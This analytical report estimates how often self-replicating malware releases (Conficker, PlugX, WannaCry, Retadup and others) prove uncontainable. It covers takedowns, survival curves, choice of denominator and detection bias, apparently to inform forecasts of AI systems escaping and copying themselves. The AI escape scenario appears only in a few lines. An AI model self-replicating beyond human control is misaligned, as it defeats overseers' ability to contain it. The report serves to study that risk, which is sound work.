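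The FBI obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 U.S. computers and networks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the owners were typically unaware of the infection.

Even if the French-led and American operations had no machines in common, together they cleaned only about a tenth as many machines as Sekoia had seen addresses in a day. The comparison is crude because it mixes addresses with machines. Sekoia also acknowledged, in an update reported by The Hacker News (2024), that the ten countries were not the worst affected. Some of them allowed removal only on certain networks.

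### Outbreaks that only seem to be over

The absence of reports is weak evidence that a virus is gone. In the 1990s, antivirus companies had almost stopped hearing about Cascade, an old and once common virus, and some people suggested it was extinct. Alan Solomon, who ran an antivirus company, tested this by releasing a version of his product that could no longer remove Cascade. Bontchev recounts in *The WildList* that the company suddenly began receiving many reports of it. Cascade had been infecting computers all along, but users had no reason to report it because their software removed it without trouble.

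Bontchev gives no figures, and the test covered only one virus and one company's customers, but direct tests are rare in this field. It means a coder should not enter "eradicated" just because reports of a release have stopped. The entry should rest on evidence from somebody who looked for the malware, such as a sinkhole operator or a company that scanned many machines.

Brain, the 1986 virus from Lahore, faded away mostly because hardware changed. It infected the boot sector of 360-kilobyte floppy disks but not hard disks, so it ran out of disks to infect as people moved to hard disks and newer kinds of floppy. Antivirus programs could also remove it, but nobody can now work out how much they contributed. Coding Brain as eradicated would count a change in the hardware market as a success for defenders. An analyst who applied that success to a new kind of replicator would be assuming a similarly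 lucky change.

A worm can also return after a successful removal. In 2019 French police took control of the server behind Retadup, a worm that spreads on USB drives. Antipov (2026), in *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили*, reports that 850,000 computers were cleaned. Around 2024, somebody began re-registering the worm's old web addresses and using them to send commands again. The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky had blocked some 15,000 infections with the revived worm, mostly in Peru, Angola, Russia and Bolivia. An analyst coding Retadup in 2020 could reasonably have entered "eradicated" and would have been wrong. Ramnit, another Windows worm, was infecting new machines within about nine months of a police takedown in 2015. A takedown should therefore count as containment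 only if the worm doesn't start growing again before the deadline.

WannaCry's kill switch stopped most of the spread but didn't remove the infections. After Marcus Hutchins registered the web address that the worm checked, most new copies quit before they could encrypt files or attack other machines. Files already encrypted stayed encrypted, and dormant copies stayed on disk and checked the address again whenever the machine restarted. Where computers couldn't reach the web directly, as on many company networks, the check failed and the worm ran in full.

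Somebody therefore has to keep the address online for as long as copies survive. If it went down, dormant copies on unpatched networks could start spreading again. In Dowdle's terms this is control, because the effort must continue. Even so, the original version was contained within a day of release. People later circulated altered versions without a working kill switch, so a coder has to decide in advance whether to count those as part of the same release.

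### Unremoved and unremovable

A million surviving copies of Conficker show that nobody removed them, but not that removal was impossible. An uncontainable release must withstand a serious effort to stop it, and many old infections have never been tested that way.

Once a worm has been made harmless, there is often little reason to get rid of it. In February 2014 Jisc (2014), which runs the network for British universities, switched off its own monitoring for Conficker, explaining that the worm posed little threat and that the system produced only a handful of alerts a day. By then the sinkholes had made Conficker nearly harmless by cutting it off from its authors. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* described it as "undead", with more than 700,000 computers still infected but no criminals able to give them orders. Asghari and colleagues suspect that some internet providers ignored Conficker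 for the same reason.

Legal risk can also leave malware in place. Sekoia could have sent a command to delete PlugX from every machine that contacted its server, but changing files on a stranger's computer without permission may be a crime, even if the change removes malware. The Record reported that the researchers worried about the legal problems of a mass removal and left the decision to national authorities. Most of those authorities never acted, so PlugX's survival in their countries is not good evidence that it was hard to remove.

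There is a serious objection to this distinction. The next outbreak will also involve owners who ignore warnings, providers that won't pay for clean-up and governments that won't authorize it. Almost any worm could be removed if everyone concerned did what a security engineer asked, so an analyst who excuses every failure of will or coordination will estimate a rate close to zero. The people who dealt with Conficker did not think a little more effort would have been enough. The Working Group named clean-up as its biggest failure. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated notices, while others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

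Conficker's harmlessness does not fully explain why owners left it in place, because some of them seem to have neglected a much more dangerous infection too. Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker logs with those for GameoverZeus, a network of infected machines that criminals had used to steal banking details. About 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker logs. Shared and changing addresses could inflate that figure, but the overlap was still 6% in a stricter day-by-day comparison.

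The objection is right about neglect but weaker about law. Owners who don't know about an infection can't respond to a greater danger, and a USB drive in a drawer stays out of reach however serious the danger is. Courts and governments can respond, as American judges did when they issued the PlugX warrants, and the judges would presumably have moved faster if the worm had been shutting down hospitals. Whether a social limit should count therefore depends on how much it would weaken in the situation the analyst wants to predict.

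Coders should record the effort and the main obstacle separately from the outcome. An effort is serious if defenders had a working method, could use it in most of the affected places, and kept at it for a reasonable part of the time allowed. The effort against Conficker was serious in the first year, because Microsoft distributed a patch and a removal tool worldwide while the coalition fought for control. The effort against PlugX was not, because only a minority of countries authorized removal. An analyst who thinks social limits are as binding as technical ones can drop the last two requirements and recalculate.

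### Releases still spreading when the record ends

A worm released in 2024 can't have a five-year outcome in 2026. Leaving out recent releases that are still spreading would bias the result toward quick successes, since an outbreak that people stopped in a week already has a clear ending. Statisticians call these cases censored because the analyst knows that the release was still spreading at a certain age but not what happened afterward.

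A survival curve uses that partial information to estimate, for each age, the share of releases still spreading. In an invented example of six releases, defenders contain three, after 2, 6 and 18 months, and the records for the other three stop at 10, 30 and 60 months with the worm still spreading. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, recalculates the share whenever defenders contain a release, using only the releases still under observation.

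| Month | Releases still spreading and under observation | Contained in that month | Estimated share still spreading afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 18 | 3 | 1 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |

Only three releases are left by month 18, because the record for one stopped at month 10. That release still counts in the two earlier calculations. The curve then stays at 44% until month 60. Dropping the three censored releases would make it look as if defenders contain every release within 18 months. The flat stretch is not very reliable, though, because after month 30 it depends on a single worm.

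The method assumes that people stop monitoring an outbreak for reasons unrelated to its course. With malware, they often stop because the outbreak is fading, as Jisc did with Conficker. Those releases were probably closer to dying out than the ones people still monitored, so the curve will overstate how long worms persist. Releases like Brain, which died out as computers changed, need a separate category, because counting them as contained would overstate defenders' success.

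Some releases stay active longer than any reasonable study would last. *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Sality, a virus whose infected machines pass instructions to one another, was active for 23 years before an international police operation disrupted it. Anyone drawing a survival curve in 2025 would have had to enter Sality as censored at 22 years.

Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani published survival curves for a much larger group of 814 viruses in *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks* (2001), using 50 months of incident reports from the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin*. Many disappeared from the reports within about two months. The rest died away roughly exponentially, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for viruses that infected start-up sectors or documents, and six to nine months for those that infected program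 files.

After one characteristic lifetime, about 37% of the viruses remain. After five years, about 1.4% (e^(−60/14)) would remain if the lifetime were 14 months, and about 0.1% if it were nine months. Still, these are long lifetimes for programs that antivirus companies could usually detect within days or weeks of the first report.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani attributed the persistence to the structure of the network. If a few computers have an enormous number of contacts, a virus that spreads poorly can survive at a low level by repeatedly passing through them. In their idealized, unlimited network, a virus could persist however weakly it spread. That would make containment harder than simple epidemic models imply, because slowing a virus down wouldn't be enough to eradicate it.

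The Cascade experiment gives reason to treat the lifetimes with caution. The data count a virus as dead once people stopped reporting it, but they may have stopped because their software handled it well. The lifetimes are best read as how long a virus caused noticeable trouble, and some of the viruses probably survived much longer.

### Outcomes for the ten cases

The table gives each case's state at 30 days, one year and five years after release, using these codes:

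- **Spreading:** it was still infecting new machines in more than isolated outbreaks.
- **Contained:** people had stopped the spread, or reduced it to isolated outbreaks, and it did not grow again before the deadline.
- **Eradicated:** no active infections remained anywhere, as a result of deliberate effort.
- **Lapsed:** the spread ended mainly for some other reason, such as the program's own design.
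- **Unknown:** the evidence doesn't settle it.

Definition (d) applies at one year. "Yes" means the release was still spreading despite a serious effort, "no" means the spread had ended, and "untested" means the release was still spreading but nobody had made a serious effort. The codes are provisional, and a second coder might well change a few.

| Case | 30 days | One year | Five years | (d) at one year | Main reason |
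|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox PARC worm | Eradicated | Eradicated | Eradicated | Not a release | The stop packet halted every copy. |
| Brain | Spreading | Spreading | Unknown | Untested | Few people had heard of viruses, and nobody organized a response. |
| Christmas Tree EXEC | Contained | Contained | Contained | No | Network operators deleted and blocked copies within days. |
| Morris worm | Contained | Eradicated | Eradicated | No | Researchers shared fixes within days, and restarting a machine killed its copies. |
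| Melissa | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The surge ended within days, but infected documents stayed in circulation. |
| Conficker | Spreading | Spreading | Spreading | Yes | Infections grew for about two years despite a patch and an industry coalition. |
| Stuxnet | Spreading | Spreading | Lapsed | Untested | It spread for about a year before anyone discovered it, and had a built-in end date in 2012. |
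| WannaCry, original version | Contained | Contained | Contained | No | The kill switch stopped most copies within a day. |
| NotPetya | Lapsed | Lapsed | Lapsed | No | It disabled the machines it infected, usually within about an hour. |
| PlugX USB worm | Spreading | Spreading | Unknown | Untested | Removal began four years after release and covered a minority of infections. |

Of the nine releases, one is uncontainable at one year, four are not, three are untested and one is unknown. The uncontainable share is 1 in 5 if only the clear answers count, but it could be as low as 1 in 9 or as high as 5 in 9, depending on what the untested and unknown cases would have shown. Like the escape codes, these fractions can't serve as a base rate, but they show how far estimates could differ because of the untested releases.

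The answer depends on the deadline. At 30 days no release gets a "yes", because the coalition against Conficker had not yet formed. A short deadline leaves defenders little time to stop a worm, but their failure counts only if they have mounted an effort to stop it, which also takes time. At five years Stuxnet becomes a "no", and Conficker is open to interpretation, because it was still infecting machines but many defenders had lost interest.

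The two confirmed escapes, Morris and NotPetya, stopped spreading within 30 days, and Conficker was not an escape. Counting only escapes therefore gives no uncontainable cases out of two.

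## Choosing a denominator when most releases are unrecorded

The nine releases coded so far are all famous. Programmers also wrote thousands of replicators that hardly anyone remembers, and the uncontainable share depends heavily on how many of those got out. Nobody kept a list of releases as they happened, so the available denominators are counts of other things, such as files, virus names and incidents at monitored companies. Each gives a rate with a different meaning.

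### Seven candidates

| Denominator | What the rate measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Samples (distinct files) | The chance that a file in a collection started an uncontainable release | One release can produce millions of files. |
| Variants (altered versions) | The chance that one version of a program proves uncontainable | Collectors disagree about how big a change makes a new version. |
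| Families (related programs) | The chance that a line of related programs ever produces an uncontainable release | A family may cover one release or hundreds. |
| Release events | The chance that one release proves uncontainable | Most releases left no record. |
| Authors able to release | The chance that a capable person or group causes an uncontainable release | Authors hide, and one author may write dozens of viruses. |
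| Calendar years | The number of uncontainable releases to expect in a year | The rate gives no information about the danger of a single release. |
| Exposed machines | The number of uncontainable releases per machine in use | The number of machines grew enormously over the period. |

The uncontainable share is a fraction of releases, so its denominator has to count release events. Other units are either proxies for releases or suited to a different question. The numerator has to use the same unit as the denominator. If five uncontainable releases came from two malware families, the numerator of the per-family rate is two.

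### IBM's monitored PCs

The best evidence on how many known viruses ever spread comes from IBM, whose High Integrity Computing Laboratory monitored several hundred thousand PCs for six years. The sample covered several countries but was biased toward the United States, and the researchers thought it typical of Fortune 500 companies. An incident began when a virus got into one of the organizations from outside. Staff recorded the date, the place, the virus, and how many PCs and diskettes it had infected. They counted it as the same incident if the virus came back because someone had missed a diskette during the clean-up.

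White, Kephart and Chess reported in *Computer Viruses* (1995) that researchers knew of thousands of viruses for DOS, then the standard PC operating system, but that fewer than 10% had turned up in an incident. In the year to mid-1995, ten viruses caused over two thirds of all incidents. A hundred others caused the rest, and most of those appeared only once. The top ten all infected boot sectors, although only about 10% of known DOS viruses did.

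Kephart and White made the same comparison in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (1992), and Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues repeated it in *Fighting Computer Viruses* (1997).

| Year of report | Known PC viruses | Share seen in the monitored PCs | Incidents due to the ten commonest viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Over 700 | 15–20% | 69% |
| 1995 | Thousands | Under 10% | Over two thirds |
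| 1997 | Over 10,000 | About 5% | Two thirds |

The share fell by at least two thirds in five years, but the number of viruses seen rose from between 100 and 140 to about 500. People were adding viruses to the collections faster than new ones were turning up in companies, so the falling share is not evidence that viruses in general had become easier to stop.

These percentages also depend on what IBM counted as one virus. Kephart and White had no rigid rule, but they generally called two viruses different if at least several bytes of code did not match. They counted a virus only once even if it encrypted itself differently in each copy. A collector who required larger differences in code would have counted fewer viruses and found a higher share of them in the wild.

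Incidents and infected PCs are also different units. During the six months when the organizations were introducing antivirus measures, the 12% of incidents that involved more than five PCs accounted for 59% of the infected PCs. By 1991 the average incident involved just 1.6 PCs. With so little spread inside the organizations, each incident was probably a separate arrival from outside, which helped the researchers.

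Confusing organizations with PCs can greatly inflate an estimate of how common viruses are. For a rival survey, the market research company Dataquest asked organizations with a total of about 600,000 PCs whether they had experienced a virus. *The New York Times* reported the result as if 63% of 600,000 PC users had. The 63% referred to organizations, and a single infected diskette was enough for an organization with 10,000 PCs to be counted. Kephart and White thought the public was hearing that the problem was about 1,000 times worse than it was.

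They converted Dataquest's 1990 figure, that 26% of organizations reported a virus, into 0.42 incidents per 1,000 PCs. At that rate, an organization with 100 PCs has a 1 − e^(−0.042), or 4.1%, chance of at least one incident in the year. The chance is 34.3% with 1,000 PCs and 98.5% with 10,000, although the risk per machine is the same.

### What the IBM sample could not see

The monitored organizations had antivirus software, trained users and a central office for reports. Kephart and White warned that their results might not apply to homes, universities or less careful businesses. Universities had a reputation for catching more viruses, so a release that spread through a few campuses and died out could easily have gone unnoticed.

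Location also made a large difference. In 1991 the researchers saw 35 different viruses in North America and 69 in the rest of the world, and they had no convincing explanation for the gap. A sample with more PCs in Asia or Eastern Europe might have included some of the "unseen" viruses.

The sample was also too small to catch most tiny outbreaks. If it contained one in every 500 of the world's PCs (an illustrative figure), a virus that infected 100 machines at random and then died out would have had an 18% chance of reaching any of the monitored ones. Many viruses appeared in the sample just once, which suggests that it missed others, and statisticians have methods for estimating how many.

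Even within the sample, the count depended on when people looked. The Michelangelo virus was due to overwrite hard disks on March 6, 1992, and alarming news stories led people to check their machines. Incident reports reached record levels in the two weeks before that date. Users found Stoned, the most common virus of the time, about three times as often as Michelangelo. White and colleagues concluded that users were finding infections that had been there for days or weeks, and that the viruses had not suddenly spread.

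### The epidemic threshold

Many of the unseen viruses may have been too feeble to spread far. White and colleagues explain this with a model from the study of disease. Each day, an infected machine has some chance of infecting another machine (the virus's birth rate) and some chance of being found and cleaned (its death rate). If the birth rate is higher than the death rate, the virus is above the epidemic threshold and may spread widely. Below the threshold, it can reach a few machines but always dies out.

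If a hypothetical virus has a birth rate of 0.10 per day and a death rate of 0.05, each infected machine infects 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 others, on average, before somebody cleans it, so the outbreak tends to grow. If the birth rate drops to 0.045, each machine infects an average of 0.9 others. A virus that starts on one machine then reaches 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 machines on average, counting the first, before it disappears.

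Being above the threshold is no guarantee of success, because the first machine might be cleaned before it infects anything. Let q be the probability that the stronger virus dies out after starting on one machine. The next thing to happen is either a clean-up, with probability 0.05 / 0.15 = 1/3, or a new infection, with probability 2/3. After a new infection there are two infected machines, and the virus dies out only if both of their lines of infection do, which has probability q². So:

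q = 1/3 + (2/3)q²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/2, and the smaller one applies to a virus above the threshold. In general, q is the death rate divided by the birth rate. This virus therefore has an even chance of dying out, usually after infecting only a handful of machines, even though it could cause an epidemic. An author who starts it on five machines instead of one cuts the chance of extinction to (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

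A capable but unlucky virus and one that had no real chance of spreading leave much the same trace: one entry in a collection and no incidents. The outcome alone doesn't show which kind a virus was, so it is hard to choose a denominator.

In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White attributed the small share of viruses seen in incidents only partly to the threshold. Kephart and colleagues also acknowledged a serious problem with the simple model. It predicts that a virus will either vanish or infect nearly every machine unless its two rates are almost equal, but many real viruses settled at a low level. People mostly swap files within small groups, and adding this to the model slowed the spread and lowered the final level, but not by enough to fit the data. The threshold is a good reason to expect many duds, but an analyst can't use it to work out how many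 of the 10,000 known viruses were duds.

A virus can also cross the threshold without any change to its code. Jerusalem, which infects program files, was among the most common viruses in 1990, but by 1994 the IBM researchers saw only five incidents of it. They attributed the decline to Windows 3.0 and 3.1, which often failed to start on machines infected with such viruses, so users had to remove the virus before they could resume work. Most boot viruses ran alongside Windows without this problem. Two of them, AntiEXE and AntiCMOS, were rare in 1994 and nearly the most common by mid-1995. "Could never have spread" therefore has to refer to the machines in use at the time.

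### Whether zoo viruses belong in the denominator

Zoo viruses are viruses that researchers know only from collections. As far as the IBM sample could show, more than 90% of the DOS viruses known in 1995 were zoo viruses. Including them makes the denominator more than ten times larger and the rate correspondingly lower.

The argument for including failed releases in the denominator is that they are still releases. An estimate of what usually happens when a virus writer releases a virus should count the attempts that failed to spread, since most apparently do fail. Excluding them also invites circular reasoning, because an analyst who removes every virus that stayed small, assuming it could not have spread further, removes the cases that would lower the rate.

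However, an entry in a malware collection doesn't show that anyone released the program. Malware developers often upload unfinished work to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs, to see whether any of them detect it. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) describes developers revising a file until no scanner detects it. The rejected drafts stay in the collection even if they never ran on a stranger's machine.

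Counting 9,000 weak viruses as contained would also overstate defenders' success, as would counting Brain as contained. This objection matters most for AI, because the people who want to apply the rate there are worried about a system that copies itself well.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different rates. Feeble viruses belong in the denominator when estimating the chance that any given release proves uncontainable, as long as there is some evidence that somebody released them. They should be left out when estimating the chance that people fail to stop something that spreads well. "Zoo virus" is a poor label for sorting them in either case, because it describes where researchers found a program.

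A better test is to run the code on machines typical of its year. A program that can't copy itself isn't a replicator, and the analyst can exclude it without knowing what happened after its release. For the rest, the analyst can fix a size in advance, such as 1,000 infected machines, and calculate a separate rate for releases that reached it. This second rate has its own bias because it leaves out the most successful containments, such as a worm that defenders stopped at 50 machines. The analyst should add a worm back to the count if the record shows that defenders stopped it early and tests show that it could have spread further.

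### What collections leave out, and what inflates them

Even the largest collection lacks several kinds of cases:

- **Releases that died unnoticed.** A virus that reaches ten machines and disappears may never come to the attention of anyone who would send in a copy.
- **Code that its author never released.** This doesn't belong in a count of releases. But an analyst who wants a rate per capable author, or who wonders how often people who write replicators let them out, would need it.
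- **Targeted tools built by states.** AV-TEST, a German institute that tests antivirus software, remarks in *Facts & Analyses on the Threat Scenario* (2020) that targeted attacks "can hardly be quantified" and seldom become public. If such a tool never leaves its target network, outsiders may never find it.

Collections may also hold malware that nobody has recognized. Van Liebergen and colleagues grouped 235 million files from VirusTotal by their structure and found 190,000 that closely resembled known malware but that no scanner had flagged.

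Errors in the other direction are much larger, at least when the unit is a file. Malware authors generate new variants automatically to get past scanners. Microsoft (2018) estimated that about 96% of malware reaches only one user on one device before another variant replaces it. One decision to release malware can therefore add an enormous number of distinct files to a collection.

Antivirus companies also give the same malware family different names, such as "zeus" and "zbot". Van Liebergen and colleagues had to expand the rules of a standard labeling tool from 1,579 to 2,496, partly to catch such aliases. Some files don't come from attackers. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced several supposed AI malware samples to researchers and to companies testing their own defenses.

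Most malware doesn't copy itself. *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) cites an estimate by Panda Software that 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007 were Trojan horses, which pose as something harmless and generally don't copy themselves, and 8% were worms. Those figures are nearly twenty years old, but they show that viruses and worms may be only a small part of a count of all malware.

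### Why a billion samples can't serve

Selinger (2026) reported in *AV-TEST Awards 2025* that AV-TEST's database of Windows malware grew from 920 million to 995 million samples between 2024 and 2025, and expected it to pass a billion by March 2026. This count has some appeal as a denominator because it is recent, precise and comes from a named testing body.

If no uncontainable release occurred during that period, the rate per sample would still fall by 7.5%, because the denominator grew by 75 million files. The drop would reflect how fast malware authors' software generated new files.

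The total also depends on who collects the samples and what they count. MalShare, a public malware repository, held 10.8 million samples in April 2026 according to its *Platform Statistics*, about one for every 92 in AV-TEST's Windows database. AV-TEST's *Malware* page gives over 450,000 new programs a day, or about 164 million a year. That is more than double the 75 million above, but the larger figure covers all operating systems and includes "potentially unwanted applications", which are not necessarily malicious.

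Dividing by a typical number of files per family wouldn't correct the figure. *EMBER2024* (2025), a dataset for training malware detectors, has 1.36 million malicious files with family labels, spread over 6,787 families. The average is about 200 files per family, but few families are close to that size. Twelve families account for 34% of all the malicious files, and 3,124 families have five files or fewer. The distribution is even more uneven for macOS malware, which *MALET & Katalina* (2026) sorts into 212 families, two of which make up over half of the malicious samples.

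File counts are also a poor guide to the number of infected machines. Marx and Dessmann mention one threat for which a scanner found 561,626 malicious files on 44,182 computers, about 13 per machine. They also compared AV-TEST's intake with the WildList, a monthly register of viruses and worms that volunteers had reported infecting users. By 2007 AV-TEST was receiving around 225,000 new malware files a month, while the WildList had gained an average of 13 entries a month since 1995. Part of the gap arose because the WildList excluded Trojans and some volunteers had stopped reporting, but neither is likely to explain a 17,000-fold difference.

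A collection of files can't even show which malware families affect users most. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared VirusTotal with alerts from one company's antivirus software on tens of millions of devices. Over one month, VirusTotal received 14.8 million files that at least four scanners flagged, while the antivirus software raised alerts for 1.9 million files. The mix of families differed so much that the researchers advised against using VirusTotal to judge a family's impact on users.

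### One numerator, four denominators

Suppose that five releases over 20 years were uncontainable, each from a different family. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Denominator | Count over 20 years | Rate | Rate in scientific notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 100,000,000 | 1 in 20 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Variants in collections | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Release events | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻³ |
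| Families seen in the wild | 500 | 1 in 100 | 1 × 10⁻² |

The highest rate is 200,000 times the lowest, though both use the same five events. Without the samples row, the spread is two orders of magnitude. The yearly rate is 5 / 20 = 0.25 whichever row the analyst uses.

The choice of denominator directly affects a forecast. If an AI system escaped once every ten years, an analyst who used the rate per family as the chance that nobody could stop it would predict one uncontainable case every 1,000 years, compared with one every 200 million years using the rate per sample.

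Only the release row fits the definition, but its count is the least certain. If the true number of releases is between 2,000 and 20,000, the rate is between 1 in 400 and 1 in 4,000. An analyst is better off publishing that whole range than a rate based on a more precise count of something else.

### Which denominator to use

The choice should follow from the question:

- **How likely is it that one more release will prove uncontainable?** Divide by release events. Variants with some evidence of release are a rough starting count, and the analyst then adds an estimate of the releases that left no record.
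- **How likely is it that people will fail to stop a replicator that spreads well?** Divide by releases that reached a size fixed in advance, plus capable ones that defenders caught earlier. This is the rate that an AI estimate would most plausibly borrow.
- **How many uncontainable releases should a government expect?** Divide by calendar years, and give the period, since a rate from the 1990s may not hold today.
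- **How often will one organization have to deal with a virus?** Count incidents and divide by machines and time. At the IBM rate of about one incident per 1,000 PCs per quarter, a well-prepared company with 500 PCs in the mid-1990s would have had about two a year.
- **How much would it help if fewer people could make such programs?** Divide by capable authors, with a gang or a government program counting as one. The number will be largely guesswork.

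Counting families is a fallback for the first two questions when the record doesn't separate one release from the next. It is also a useful check on whether releases are independent. If all the uncontainable releases come from one or two families, there are fewer independent cases than releases. Sample totals are suitable only for measuring how many files antivirus companies have to process.

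## Correcting for the records' bias toward large outbreaks

Large outbreaks attract attention, so they are more likely to be recorded, and outbreaks that nobody can stop tend to become large. If the share of releases that are uncontainable is calculated only from recorded cases, it will therefore be too high, possibly by a factor of ten or more.

### A list of very expensive worms

The list of major worms that Halstead and Righetti use comes from Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher. His *Perception Shapes Reality* (2024) lists 21 cyber catastrophes between 1998 and 2017. To qualify, an attack needed a public loss estimate of at least $800 million in 2023 dollars and had to affect a "significant" number of companies. Halstead and Righetti, who corresponded with Johansmeyer, report that more than ten companies would plausibly be enough and more than 25 definitely would.

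They count 17 of the 21 as worms. They leave out Stuxnet because they couldn't trace its damage figure and doubt that it reached the threshold. They also leave out Chernobyl, a virus that infects program files. Anyone estimating a base rate for replicators would have to consider both, since both copy themselves.

Johansmeyer started with a threshold of $1 billion and lowered it to include Sasser and CryptoLocker, at $900 million each, explaining that with so little history every extra record helps. Sasser is therefore among the 17 worms only because Johansmeyer lowered the threshold after seeing the data. That does little harm in a study of insurance losses, but when estimating a base rate, fixing the definitions in advance is meant to prevent such changes.

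The damage figures are weak. Johansmeyer, in *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, concedes that many come from popular media sites and corporate blogs, with almost no information about method. Halstead and Righetti think the totals for the SoBig and MyDoom worms, $65 billion and $67 billion, are far too high. Estimates for SoBig at a 2003 congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Johansmeyer used $1.3 billion for Melissa, but its author admitted to roughly $80 million, which would fall far below the threshold even after adjusting for inflation.

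Mimail, a 2003 email worm, is on the list with $8.9 billion in damage, not adjusted for inflation. The only infection count Halstead and Righetti give for it is about 21,000 machines, which implies more than $400,000 in damage per machine. Their estimate for NotPetya, which wiped whole disks, is about $17,000 per machine. Either the infection count for Mimail is much too low or the damage figure is much too high.

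Halstead and Righetti nevertheless trust the list's main pattern, that major worms became much rarer after 2005. They found no reason to think that the exaggeration changed over time, so it shouldn't create a false decline. Separate counts show that many early worms infected hundreds of thousands or millions of machines. Worms also became harder to write. Microsoft's filters caught over 90% of spam by 2004, and Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate by Calleja and colleagues that the average effort behind a piece of malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018.

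Their claim that the exaggeration stayed constant is doubtful, partly because of evidence in their own appendix. Many of the largest early figures came from mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of inflating damage to attract customers. By its figures, damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, compared with only 1.6-fold in a survey by the FBI and the Computer Security Institute. If mi2g was inflating losses in 2003 and nobody was doing so in 2013, a worm could get onto the list more easily in 2003. The infection counts and the security improvements are better evidence of the decline, though they don't show how steep it was.

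A damage threshold also excludes worms that spread widely but have no damage estimate. BadTrans.B, an email worm from late 2001, is not on Johansmeyer's list, but *PC Viruses In-the-Wild* (Wells, 2002), an issue of the WildList, shows that 47 of 70 participants had reported it. Fewer had reported SirCam (43) and Nimda (40), which are both on Johansmeyer's list.

Johansmeyer's (2026) update, *Rewriting History*, drops Stuxnet and adds four events from 2023 and 2024, none of them a worm. Johansmeyer decided against a lower threshold because smaller events "tend not to receive public attention", which leaves little data on them. Insurers can tolerate that gap because small events cost little, but those events probably make up most of the denominator of a base rate.

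### How uneven recording distorts the share

Suppose, for illustration, that people have released 1,000 replicators and 20 of them were uncontainable. Nearly all of those 20 left a record, but few of the others did.

| Outcome | Actual releases | Detection probability | Releases in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontainable | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| All others | 980 | 5% | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 68 |

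Anyone working from the record would find that 19 releases out of 68, or 28%, were uncontainable. The true share is 2%.

An analyst who knows the detection probabilities can correct the bias by weighting each recorded case by one divided by its detection probability. Each recorded case then also represents similar cases that went unrecorded. The 19 uncontainable releases become 19 / 0.95 = 20, and the 49 others become 49 / 0.05 = 980, which restores the true share of 2%. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and polling firms use the same idea when they give more weight to people who rarely answer surveys.

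For the share, only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. This is easiest to see with odds, meaning uncontainable releases divided by all others:

true odds = recorded odds × (detection probability of others / detection probability of uncontainable releases)

In the example, the corrected odds that a release was uncontainable are 19/49 × 0.05/0.95 = 1/49, the same as 20 to 980. An analyst could correct the share without knowing what fraction of all releases left a record, given good evidence that uncontainable releases were about 19 times as likely as the others to leave one.

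The corrected share is very sensitive to the probability that an ordinary release is detected, which nobody has measured. If that probability is 1% instead of 5%, the 49 ordinary releases among the 68 recorded cases represent an estimated 4,900 releases, and the share falls to 0.4%. If it is 20%, they represent 245, and the share rises to 7.5%.

### Viruses that reported themselves

Measuring a detection probability requires a count of infections that doesn't depend on people reporting them. Two 1998 macro viruses, which spread in Word documents, provided such counts because their authors wanted to taunt antivirus researchers. Bontchev, who was a reporter for the WildList, describes both viruses in his critique of it.

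Whenever the Groov.A virus copied itself, it uploaded a small file to the server of FRISK Software, the Icelandic antivirus company where Bontchev worked. The company received several hundred thousand of these files. An infected machine typically sent five to seven before its owner discovered the virus, so Bontchev concluded that Groov.A had infected tens of thousands of machines. FRISK received only two reports of the virus that included a sample. The WildList required a sample because many antivirus programs couldn't tell closely related viruses apart.

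If Groov.A infected 20,000 machines, its two reports amount to one per 10,000 machines. If every infected machine independently has that chance of producing a report, an outbreak on n machines produces n/10,000 reports on average, and the chance of getting none is e^(−n/10,000).

| Infected machines | Average number of reports | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
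| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures are rough. The two reports are only those that reached FRISK, and other companies also received some. By September 2002, Wells listed six reporters for Groov.A. If all the reporters together received one report per 1,000 machines, an outbreak on 1,000 machines would have a 63% chance of producing at least one report and a 26% chance of producing at least two. But the upload worked properly only on Windows 98, so Bontchev may have underestimated the number of infections, which would make the reporting rate even lower.

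The assumption of independence fails when many of the machines belong to one organization. Bontchev mentions an American customer that found 3,500 of its workstations infected with Ded.A, a Russian virus that had been rare in the United States. Somebody had downloaded it to test antivirus products and accidentally released it. Such an outbreak may produce only one call to one antivirus company, however many machines it reaches. This accidental escape from a test is known only because the customer investigated.

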